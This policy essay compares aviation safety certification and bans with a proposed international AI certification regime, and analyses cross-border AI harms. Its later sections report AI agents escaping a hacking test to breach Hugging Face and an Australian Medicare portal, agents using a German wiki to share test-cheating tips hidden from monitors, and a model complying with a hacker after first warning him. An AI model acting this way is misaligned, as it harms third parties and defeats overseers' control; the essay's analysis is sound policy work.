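# Market exclusion and AI risks that cross borders without trade

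## Certifying countries for market access, in aviation and in proposals for AI

Market exclusion is one way for countries to hold each other to safety standards. A country refuses imports or services from places that fall short of an agreed standard. Civil aviation works partly this way. Every airline gets its operating licence from a regulator in its home country. Governments can't inspect every foreign aircraft that lands in their territory, so they check the home regulator instead. If that regulator does its job badly, other countries can bar its airlines or stop them from adding flights, including airlines that are well run.

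In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar system for AI, which they call jurisdictional certification. An international body would judge whether a country's regulator meets agreed standards, instead of judging each company or product. Countries could then refuse AI from any country that lacks a certificate.

An unsafe airliner mostly endangers the people who board it, so a country that keeps it out avoids most of its own risk. A dangerous AI system, however, can harm people in a country that has never bought or used it, or has even banned it. It is not obvious what exclusion can do to prevent such harm.

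### How ICAO audits states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, was created by a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention, and has 193 member states. The members agree on minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences, airworthiness and accident investigation, and each state writes them into its own law. States also enforce the standards themselves, and ICAO calls interpreting and implementing them a "sovereign regulatory responsibility" of state authorities. ICAO cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for a poor safety record, according to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021).

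It does have auditors. They work through a standard list of questions about a state's aviation system, covering eight areas that run from legislation to aerodromes, and the answers produce a score that ICAO calls effective implementation:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 600 satisfactory answers to 800 applicable questions would score 75 per cent. Some questions cover what the state has set up, such as laws, an aviation authority and trained inspectors. Others cover what it does with them, such as whether inspections take place and whether anyone fixes the faults. By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit work in 187 states, which together oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

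ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average score had reached only 69 per cent in 2025, and that states were weakest at resolving known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections. Auditors also find problems faster than states clear them. In 2025 they identified 2,862 and closed 985, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's audit programme.

ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline keep using its licence although the airline fails the minimum requirements, and the lapse puts international flights at immediate risk. It then gives the technical details to all its members, and each member decides whether to act on them. By ICAO's count, nine of these concerns, in six states, remained unresolved at the end of 2024. ICAO cautions that a concern does not prove that any particular airline is unsafe, because its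 auditors examine the government authority and not the airlines.

### What the United States and the European Union do about a failing regulator

The United States runs its own check in addition to ICAO's. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation safety regulator, when a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA to evaluate the regulator in the airline's home country. Under its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme, the FAA assesses whether that regulator meets ICAO's standards, then places the whole country in Category 1 if it does or Category 2 if it does not.

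The FAA's rule is milder than Trager and colleagues describe when they write that it can prohibit a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines that already fly to the United States when their country drops to Category 2 may continue at current levels under closer FAA surveillance, but they may not expand or change those services. If a country has no airline serving the United States at the time, its airlines may not start. In both cases, airlines can still offer new flights on a wet-leased aircraft, which in practice means hiring a plane and its crew from an American airline or an approved airline in a Category 1 country.

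The FAA can also freeze a country's direct services at their existing level before it reaches a decision. The freeze starts when the FAA notifies the foreign regulator of its concerns and lasts through the review, according to *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, a summary of the current rules by the law firm Cozen O'Connor.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. The restoration allowed Mexican airlines to add routes to the United States again, and American airlines to resume selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Thai airlines could not launch or expand services to the United States from 2015 until April 2025, according to The Star's *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*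 (2025). The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), dated April 2025, still listed Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

A rating applies only to services to and from the United States and to flights elsewhere that carry an American airline's code, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. For an American who buys a ticket for a domestic flight inside a Category 2 country, the rating is only a public warning.

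The European Union is stricter. Since 2006 the European Commission has published a list of airlines banned from the EU, fully or in part, and an air safety committee normally meets two or three times a year to review it, according to the Commission. Banned airlines cannot fly over EU territory either, as Delpero (2026) notes in *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*. Unlike the United States, the EU does not exempt existing services. Air Express Algeria lost all rights to operate in the EU when the Commission added it to the list in June 2026.

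After that update the list held 154 airlines. Of these, 126 come from 16 countries whose regulators the Commission considers inadequate, including Afghanistan, Nepal and Tanzania (Euronews, 2026). Another 22 are Russian. The remaining six are listed for their own failings, so the EU, unlike ICAO or the FAA programme, judges individual airlines as well as countries. In the same update, the Commission removed every Kyrgyz airline, crediting the country with progress in oversight over the past 20 years.

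The list also has some effect outside EU airspace. Delpero notes that it can include airlines with no flights to Europe, as a warning to travellers. In a survey that the Commission published alongside the update, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. However, only 12 per cent check the list before they fly, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

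Aviation has no single certificate that opens every market. ICAO measures and reports how countries perform, but the United States and the European Union each decide what counts as failure and impose different penalties. The AI proposal would move that decision to the international level, which is a bigger change than the comparison with ICAO suggests.

### The proposal for an International AI Organization

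Developers train a modern AI model by running huge quantities of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone who obtains the files containing the weights can copy them and run the model, which takes far less computing power than training it. A model has open weights if its developer publishes these files for anyone to download, run and alter. A frontier model is a general-purpose model capable enough to threaten public safety. Trager and colleagues mainly want to regulate frontier models. Internal use means that a developer runs a model for its own testing or research without selling access to it.

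They propose an International AI Organization that would cover only civilian AI, since they expect agreement on military systems to come more slowly. To certify a country, the organization would check whether it has written the international standards into law and can reliably enforce them. National regulators would still supervise their own companies, mainly because international inspectors with deep access to the leading developers could learn how to build the most advanced systems, and that knowledge could then spread. A country too small to run its own AI regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but would remain responsible for punishing them.

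Enforcement starts with imports. Participating countries would pass laws that allow the import or sale of relevant AI products only if their supply chains run entirely through certified countries. The proposed import standards would require any AI involved in developing a product to have been trained in a certified country. Read literally, this standard could exclude a car because its engineers had designed the brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also argue that such import bans would be lawful under world trade rules, which let countries restrict trade for safety or national security if they do not discriminate arbitrarily.

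Members could also refuse to export AI inputs to uncertified countries, especially the specialised chips that training requires, and could withhold finished models too. A country would need a certificate to buy these exports but might still be refused, because governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons.

International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a rule-breaker also harms the punisher, for example through lost trade, and each country would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A member that kept buying AI from an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets. Countries would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

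Compulsory trade bans have drawbacks, which the proposal acknowledges. A pact that requires them takes more political will to launch than one that only invites them. It could also collapse after a few departures, because if a big market left, the remaining members would have to cut off trade with it or weaken the rule. The great powers' interests also diverge more over AI than over aviation, so even the membership of the organization's board would be contentious. One fallback is to begin with a small group of like-minded countries and add others later, though those left out at first would see the organization as less legitimate.

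The proposal sketches three kinds of licence that a certified country would have to require at home. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform). Companies that train models on a large scale would also need a licence. Data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 data-centre chips, would need one too, and would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects.

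The two sample limits are reasonably consistent, since a data centre at the size limit could train a model at the computation limit in roughly a month. This assumes that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, which is fair for the better chips of 2023. A thousand of them would then perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second and reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Trager and colleagues offered both figures in 2023 as illustrations. They expected the computation threshold to need regular adjustment, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

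### Three ways exclusion could protect a country

Trager and colleagues list as one benefit of joining that "All states can protect themselves from the harms of AI" while keeping access to an international market. They also say that AI harms cross borders, through thieves who copy a model and carry it abroad, phishing campaigns aimed at people in any country, and biological or chemical agents released far from where someone designed them with AI. An import ban stops none of these directly. Both statements can be true only if the scheme protects countries in some way other than keeping products out, and the proposal does not distinguish between these kinds of protection.

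Excluding a country from a market can reduce risk in three ways. Shielding is the direct protection a country gets by keeping a dangerous product outside its borders. Pressure is the effect on the excluded country, which loses customers and so has a reason to meet the standard. Input denial means withholding chips, models or other ingredients so that an uncertified country is less able to build dangerous systems. A single policy can work in more than one of these ways. The EU's aviation ban shields by keeping aircraft out, and it also gives the excluded country a reason to improve. An American Category 2 rating allows existing flights to continue, so most of any benefit has to come from pressure.

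An import ban protects a country from some dangers more than others. The shielded share is the fraction of a country's expected harm from a foreign source that a complete import ban would remove. If a country expects 100 units of harm a year from a foreign product, and 30 would still arrive under a perfectly enforced ban, the shielded share is 70 per cent. Those 30 units are spillover without trade, meaning harm that reaches a country even though it imported nothing from the place where the harm began.

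That leaves pressure and input denial as the ways to address spillover. Pressure works only if a government wants market access enough to change its rules, and input denial only if the country cannot make the inputs or get them elsewhere. The hard case for both is a holdout, a country that can build dangerous AI and stays outside the certification regime. A developer there could keep a frontier model entirely for internal use and still suffer a loss of control, in which the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Other countries could not have prevented this by blocking imports, because the developer had exported nothing.

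## How far exclusion shields the excluding state in aviation

Exclusion shields the excluding state best in aviation, provided that the people in danger are the ones who fly with the excluded airline. Accident records can help check this condition, and simple algebra shows how much the shielding depends on it.

### Deaths aboard and on the ground

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported in its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) that eight fatal accidents in 2025 killed 394 people aboard airliners and 35 on the ground or in other aircraft. About 92 per cent of those who died were on the airliners. Of the other 35, three died in a helicopter that collided with an airliner over Washington in January, and 19 died in June when an airliner crashed in Ahmedabad, India, also killing 241 people aboard.

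One year is a small sample, and the Ahmedabad crash alone accounts for more than half of the deaths outside the airliners. In 2023, IATA began including accidents that kill only people outside the aircraft, so there is no long series in its figures to compare with 2025.

Even so, the remaining 8 per cent probably overstates what a ban would miss. When airliners kill people on the ground, it is mostly near airports, during take-off or landing. The Ahmedabad aircraft, which belonged to an Indian airline, crashed seconds after leaving the runway. If it had belonged to a foreign airline that India had barred, the ban would have saved the people on the ground as well as those aboard.

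A government can also close its airspace to aircraft that pass overhead without landing, as the EU does to the airlines on its ban list. Since 2014 foreign airlines have also needed a safety authorisation to fly to the EU, but it does not cover overflights, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019), a review of the ban list. Once a country has closed both its airports and its airspace to an airline, that airline's aircraft could kill people on the ground there only if they strayed across the border.

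### Calculating the shielded share

Suppose country i is deciding whether to ban a product from country j. The harm it can expect from j in a year is:

expected harm = r × (t × m + s)

Here r is the chance of a failure in j that year, and t is the harm that a failure would do to country i through imports if i imported as much as it could. m is the actual level of imports, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), and s is the harm that a failure would do to i by every other route.

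A complete ban sets m to 0, which leaves r × s. The fraction of the harm that disappears is the shielded share:

shielded share = tm ÷ (tm + s)

The table gives two illustrative examples with invented numbers. In one, a country buys flights from a foreign airline whose regulator is weak. In the other, it buys electricity from a nuclear reactor just across the border. The harm that comes with the import is losing that electricity in a reactor accident, but fallout carried on the wind would cause most of the damage.

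| | Foreign airline | Reactor across the border |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in a year (r) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harm through imports at the maximum level (t) | 98 | 10 |
| Import level before the ban (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm by other routes (s) | 1 | 495 |
| Expected harm before the ban | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Expected harm after the ban | 0.02 | 9.90 |
| Shielded share | 98% | 1% |

The chance of failure, r, cancels out of the shielded share, so banning a more dangerous supplier removes more harm but the same fraction of it. Pressure and input denial are meant to lower r itself. If pressure halved the chance of a reactor accident, it would remove 5 units of expected harm, 50 times as much as refusing the electricity. For the airline, halving r would remove only 0.5 units, while the ban removes 0.98.

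The shielded share also depends on how much the country was importing. If the airline's customer had bought only a hundredth of the maximum, the share would drop from 98 per cent to about half, because there would be little trade to stop.

The formula assumes that a ban brings imports to zero and does not push people towards the same danger by another route, but neither is guaranteed.

### Bans that leave some flights in place

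Before 2006 each EU country decided for itself which airlines to bar. Early in 2005 several of them banned a foreign airline that others still allowed in. According to the European Commission, the airline moved its flights to the nearest airports in countries that would take it, and its passengers travelled the rest of the way by bus. Passengers from the countries that had imposed the ban were still boarding the same aircraft, so m had barely changed. The airline's home country also retaliated against airlines from those countries. The episode helped persuade the EU to adopt a common list.

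Operators can also evade a common list of banned airlines. Some have moved their aircraft, managers and staff from a banned country to another and started again under a new licence. The Commission says it investigated these successor airlines and acted against them where necessary. Tracking them is manageable because each airline needs a licence, a fleet and permission to land.

Under the American system, which is not designed to bring m to zero, a Category 2 rating leaves existing flights in place. It therefore holds m roughly where it was and shields Americans only from the extra flights that the airlines would otherwise have added.

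### Whether bans have lowered accident rates

An airline banned from flying to Europe can't crash there. But there is little evidence on how many accidents it would have had on its European routes, or on how safely its former passengers travel instead.

The Commission has reviewed its list of banned airlines twice and approved of it both times. In the earlier review, it found the list "an efficient dissuasive measure", AeroSafety World (2010) reported. The 2019 evaluation drew on documents, 44 interviews, an online survey and three case studies, among other sources, but did not compare the accident rates of banned airlines with those of any other group. Of the survey's 103 valid replies, 71 came from EU bodies or the authorities of EU member states, which together run the list. The case studies covered Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia. The evaluators deliberately looked for cases in which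 airlines had later come off the list, and they did no case study of a country that had stayed on it from the start.

One useful series in the evaluation comes from European inspectors, who check foreign aircraft on the ground and score airlines on the faults they find. A lower score means fewer or less serious faults. The average score fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 by February 2018, so about four-fifths of the improvement came in the first three years of the list.

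The timing is consistent with the ban having worked, but also with other explanations. The average would fall if the worst airlines disappeared from European airports, even if no airline became safer. This hardly matters for shielding, since Europeans benefit either way. The bigger problems are that the score measures faults rather than accidents and that there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the list. The inspection programme also spread to more countries during the period, which makes the early and late averages harder to compare.

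Other researchers have studied whether greater compliance with international standards is associated with fewer deaths. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) modelled countries' aviation deaths using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events. They found that deaths were associated with compliance, national income and population. In an earlier master's thesis of the same title, Spence (2013) found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry.

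This matters for certification, because a ban based on a country's audit results would be pointless if those results were unrelated to danger. But it does not show that bans save lives, because a competent government may both pass its audits and have good airports, well-trained pilots and modern aircraft.

IATA's figures have the same weakness. Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for airlines that had not. But the audited airlines mainly fly jets and the others mainly fly smaller propeller aircraft, so not all of the gap can be attributed to the audit.

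To show the effect of its audits over a longer period, ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* compares actual fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 to the growth in traffic. Actual accidents fell while the projection rose. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors", including better technology. The comparison can't separate the effect of the audits from that of the other factors, and it doesn't test the effect of bans.

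*The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021) studies the American downgrade of Malaysia's rating with a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. It measures economic effects, not safety.

Accidents are so rare that it would be hard to detect a change in safety with the same method. By IATA's count, in which most accidents are non-fatal, airlines based in Africa averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, against 1.11 for European airlines. A hypothetical country whose airlines made 50,000 flights a year at the African rate could expect 2.3 accidents in five years, or 1.2 if a ban led to reforms that halved the rate. Even without reform, it would have about a one in three chance of seeing no more than one accident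 in those five years. A researcher looking at that country alone could not tell whether a low count was due to reform or chance.

The same rates allow a rough estimate of how much a ban protects the excluding state. If a ban moved 100,000 flights from airlines at the African average to airlines at the European average, it would prevent about 0.8 accidents. About one accident in six worldwide was fatal in 2025, and at that ratio the ban would prevent roughly one fatal accident for every 800,000 flights moved. This estimate assumes that the banned airlines are typical of their region, though they may well be worse, and that their accident rate on European routes would match their rate at home.

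### Travellers who meet the risk abroad

An EU ban applies only within the EU, so a banned airline can still fly at home and to other destinations outside the EU, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom explains in *EU-imposed operating bans in air transport*. Europeans who board one of its aircraft abroad face the same risk as the other passengers. In the model, their deaths belong in s.

The crashes that led to the EU list show how far a ban can protect the people of the state that imposes it. In 1996 a Turkish charter airliner crashed after leaving the Dominican Republic, killing 189 people, 176 of them European passengers. In 2004 an Egyptian charter airliner crashed after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, killing 148, most of them European. Both were flying to Europe, so a European ban on the airlines would have stopped the flights, even though they crashed far away.

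Six more accidents followed in five weeks in August and September 2005. A Tunisian aircraft came down near Palermo after taking off in Italy, and a Colombian aircraft crashed on its way to the French island of Martinique. A European ban could have stopped both flights, but not the domestic flights that crashed in Peru and Indonesia. A ban limited to airlines from outside the EU would also have missed the Cypriot airliner that crashed near Athens, killing 121 people, although EU rules also allow bans on member states' airlines.

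Yemenia flight 626 is a harder case, because French inspectors already had doubts about the aircraft. On 30 June 2009 an Airbus A310 flying from Sana'a, Yemen, crashed into the sea as it approached the Comoros. Of the 153 people aboard, only a 12-year-old girl survived. More than 60 of the victims were French citizens, many of whom had left France on a different Yemenia aircraft and changed planes in Sana'a.

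Dominique Bussereau, then France's transport minister, said that inspectors had found numerous faults on the A310 in 2007 and that it had not returned to France since. He also told parliament that France had excluded that aircraft. But Yemenia itself was not on the EU list. The airline was under closer checks and could still fly to France with other aircraft, whose passengers then transferred to the A310 that France would not accept.

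Barring the whole airline would have closed that connection. Some passengers would have found a safer way to the Comoros, and others might have reached Sana'a on another airline and boarded the same A310. EU rules would also have helped a little. Ticket sellers must tell passengers which airline will operate each flight, and a passenger whose journey starts in the EU can claim a refund or another route if a later leg outside the EU is on a banned airline. These protections did not apply to Yemenia because it was not banned.

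The faults that France found may not have contributed to the crash. The official inquiry attributed it to the crew's handling of the aircraft, which stalled during the approach. Excluding one aircraft because of its condition would not have protected passengers from that danger, even on flights to Paris. An audit of Yemen's regulator might have found weaknesses in training and supervision, but at the end of 2024 Yemen was still one of six countries that ICAO had never audited.

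Governments can go further and stop flights to a dangerous place. In 2015 the United Kingdom halted all its flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Trager and colleagues use this example to show how one country's decision can influence others. The halt also shielded British holidaymakers, though a determined traveller could still fly there through a third country.

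### Excluding a leading country's aircraft

The groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX tested shielding differently, because the danger came from the United States, whose safety judgements most other countries were used to accepting. The FAA had approved the design, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its work. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

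China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. The EU followed on 12 March with an order that covered its own airlines' flights and foreign airlines' flights to and from Europe. The FAA was still saying that it had no basis for a grounding, but it changed its position on 13 March.

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to an analysis that a US House committee released in December 2019. A country that grounded the aircraft removed its share of that risk immediately, without waiting for Boeing to repair the software or for the FAA to admit a mistake.

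Since the United States acted only two days after China, going first probably made China just slightly safer. The larger benefit was independence from the FAA. If the FAA had held out for a year, the Chinese and EU bans would have protected people flying within China or the EU from the fault throughout that time. Their citizens would still have been at risk on a 737 MAX in the United States, just as French citizens had been at risk in Yemen.

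Exclusion protects the excluding state in aviation because the harm occurs where the product is. A faulty airliner can kill the people aboard and those beneath it, and a government can ban it from its airspace. It can do so however powerful the exporting country is and however badly that country regulates. Regulators can also detect an approaching airliner, which makes a ban fairly easy to enforce.

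The scale of each failure also matters. Two crashes exposed the fault in the 737 MAX, and countries that had not lost an aircraft still had time to ban the plane. If a first failure is large enough to reach other countries, a ban that follows comes too late to protect them from it.

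## How AI harms cross borders, with and without trade

Countries could ground the 737 MAX because the danger was in a particular aircraft, which needed their permission to land. Some AI harms also arrive with an imported product, but others can reach a country that has no dealings with the developer. The table lists six routes and, for each, whether a complete import ban in the harmed country would stop the harm.

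| Route | Would an import ban stop it? |
|---|---|
| A faulty product or service from abroad | Mostly |
| Open or stolen weights that people run locally | Only among people who obey the ban |
| An attack by someone abroad using a model there | No |
| An accident while a developer trains, tests or internally uses a model | No |
| A pathogen that someone designs with AI help and releases elsewhere | No |
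| A lasting loss of control | Only the part that depends on imported systems |

The routes can overlap. For example, a criminal abroad might attack a hospital with a model whose weights anyone can download. The strength of the evidence also varies by route. Faulty products, criminal misuse and accidents inside AI companies have all done harm, though nothing close to a catastrophe. An epidemic started with AI's help and a lasting loss of control over AI are still forecasts, based on laboratory tests and argument.

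### Faulty products and services

When the harm falls on the customer, an import ban works against AI much as it does against airlines. If a country's hospitals can't buy a model, for example, the model can't misdiagnose their patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes harms of this kind that have already happened, including medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. In one study it cites, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of the medical questions researchers asked.

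A bank that scores loan applicants with a biased foreign model harms people who never chose to use the model, but a ban also protects them because they live where the bank operates. A ban would also protect against much of the harm from companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend. These apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

A ban could prevent a lot of harm because countries import a lot of AI. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, and most countries buy it from abroad because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Banning a faulty medical chatbot could prevent nearly as large a share of its harm as banning an unsafe airline would.

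A ban that shields a country from a product's harms also removes its benefits. A hospital that gives up a model because it gets some diagnoses wrong also gives up the cases the model would have caught. This is an argument for certification over a blanket ban on foreign AI, because certification would let a country keep buying from places whose regulators it trusts.

One kind of faulty product that is harder to keep out is ordinary software that a foreign company has written with AI. Code from AI systems often contains bugs, some of which create security holes, and the buyer may import the software without knowing that AI helped write it. The rule that Trager and colleagues propose applies to the whole supply chain, so it would cover this case. But a customs officer can't tell from a finished program which model wrote part of it, so enforcement would depend largely on what suppliers declared.

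The other is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision, for example by running programs or using websites. An agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone can step in. If a customer in one country sends an agent to do a job online and it damages a computer in another, an import ban in the second country would not prevent the damage.

### Weights that people download and keep

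An open-weight model enters a country as a set of files. Once people have downloaded them, they need nothing more from the developer, so a government has no continuing service to cut off, and the developer cannot recall the files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily than those of a closed one, and can run it where nobody monitors them. Stolen weights create the same problem.

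An import ban would still have some effect. Hospitals, banks and government offices generally obey the law, so they would stop using the model, and its errors would no longer reach their patients and customers. A criminal who wants the model for fraud has much less reason to comply. A copied model is also harder to track than a banned airline that starts again under a new name, because running the model takes only a suitable computer.

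A ban on open weights could weaken a country's defences. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face defended itself with the help of a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). If the United States had banned Chinese models, a law-abiding victim would have lost that help, while attackers could have kept using any models they had already downloaded.

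Even if a government somehow found and deleted every copy within its borders, people elsewhere could still use theirs against that country over the internet.

### Attacks by people abroad

Criminals do not need open weights to attack another country. They can rent a commercial model.

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used AI to break into Mexican government networks. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, reconstructed the campaign from forensic material it had recovered. According to Gambit's count, reported in Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), the attacker compromised at least nine public bodies, took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million citizen records, or about 150 gigabytes of data. Mexico has roughly 130 million people, so the total must include more than one record for many of them. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used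 Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which covered the first findings, reported that the stolen data included tax and voter information.

The attacker used Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both were commercial products that customers reached over the internet. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report in which the researchers say Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, and executed thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

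Gambit published its first findings on 25 February 2026. It held back the full technical report until 10 April to give the affected bodies more time to respond, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*.

Whether a Mexican ban on these models would have helped depends partly on where the attacker was, which the researchers did not establish. A ban would have been an obstacle to someone in Mexico, although a person capable of breaking into nine public bodies could probably have opened an account through another country. It would not have affected someone abroad, because the attack required access to Mexican computers and to an American AI service, and neither depended on Anthropic or OpenAI having customers in Mexico.

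Anthropic could close the accounts because the attacker relied on its service. Mexico therefore depended on Anthropic's safeguards, which Mexican regulators had no part in supervising. A certification regime could help here if it made the developer's home regulator require better safeguards, but keeping the developer's products out of Mexico would not provide that benefit.

The Mexican case is not typical, because it is unusually large and well documented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found that criminal groups and attackers linked to governments were using general-purpose AI, and that so far it had mostly made known kinds of attack faster or more numerous. The report left open how much of the recent rise in attacks was due to AI, since some of it might reflect better detection, and whether attackers or defenders would gain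 more in the long run. In one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability as useful for repairing software as for attacking it.

There is less doubt that people use AI to produce material for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. But nobody has systematic data on how common or severe these harms are or, therefore, on how much of the harm in a given country starts abroad.

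### Accidents inside AI companies

The clearest examples of spillover without trade involve models that a developer was only training, testing or using internally. In these cases, nobody intended an attack, and the victims had not bought the systems that harmed them.

#### The breach of Hugging Face

During an OpenAI test of how well several models could hack, the models' agents got out of the test environment. They were looking for answers to the test, and some searched other companies' computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

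Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at the University of Oxford, called this a problem of misspecified goals and said the model "wasn't malicious".

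The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four other services that its models had accessed during the incident.

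Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. According to OpenAI, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, and it notified Hugging Face and the public the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

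In both versions, the victim found out before the developer did, even though the developer had earlier warning signs. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

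Much of the public record comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is portrayed. It brought in outside researchers to examine the incident but set the terms of their review. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers looked at roughly one week and had only a few days on site.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on public sale on 9 July. The agents first gained access to Hugging Face accounts the next day. But customers could not buy what was running in the test. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and intelligence agency, stressed that OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the safeguards that restrict dangerous hacking in normal use. A foreign inspector who examined GPT-5.6 as a product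 would have seen it with those safeguards on, and would not have seen the research model.

This was largely a domestic accident, since OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American. But the agents went to Hugging Face as a likely source of answers, regardless of its nationality. If Hugging Face had been in a country that banned every OpenAI product, the test would have gone ahead in the same way.

#### The German wiki

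Another group of OpenAI's agents had already taken over a foreign website, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki called DseWiki. For about two months in 2026, they used it to exchange tips on cheating in their tests and hiding the cheating from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits, or about 250 a day.

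The harm was minor and fell on the people who looked after the site. Its moderators noticed the pages on their own and began deleting them in June. One agent then directed the others to a backup page. The activity later stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki that the researchers linked to OpenAI. They took this as a sign that OpenAI's employees had found out and shut the agents down.

OpenAI confirmed its role only after Reuters had reported the story. By 7 September the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the takeover.

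The agents were doing evaluation tasks for OpenAI, so this was internal use. A German ban on ChatGPT would have taken the product away from German customers without protecting the wiki, because anyone on the internet could edit it.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into the portal after it tried and failed, on 19 June, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this account, drawing on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

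Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, gave a similar assurance about personal information but qualified it with "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The known damage was therefore small, but Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been breached.

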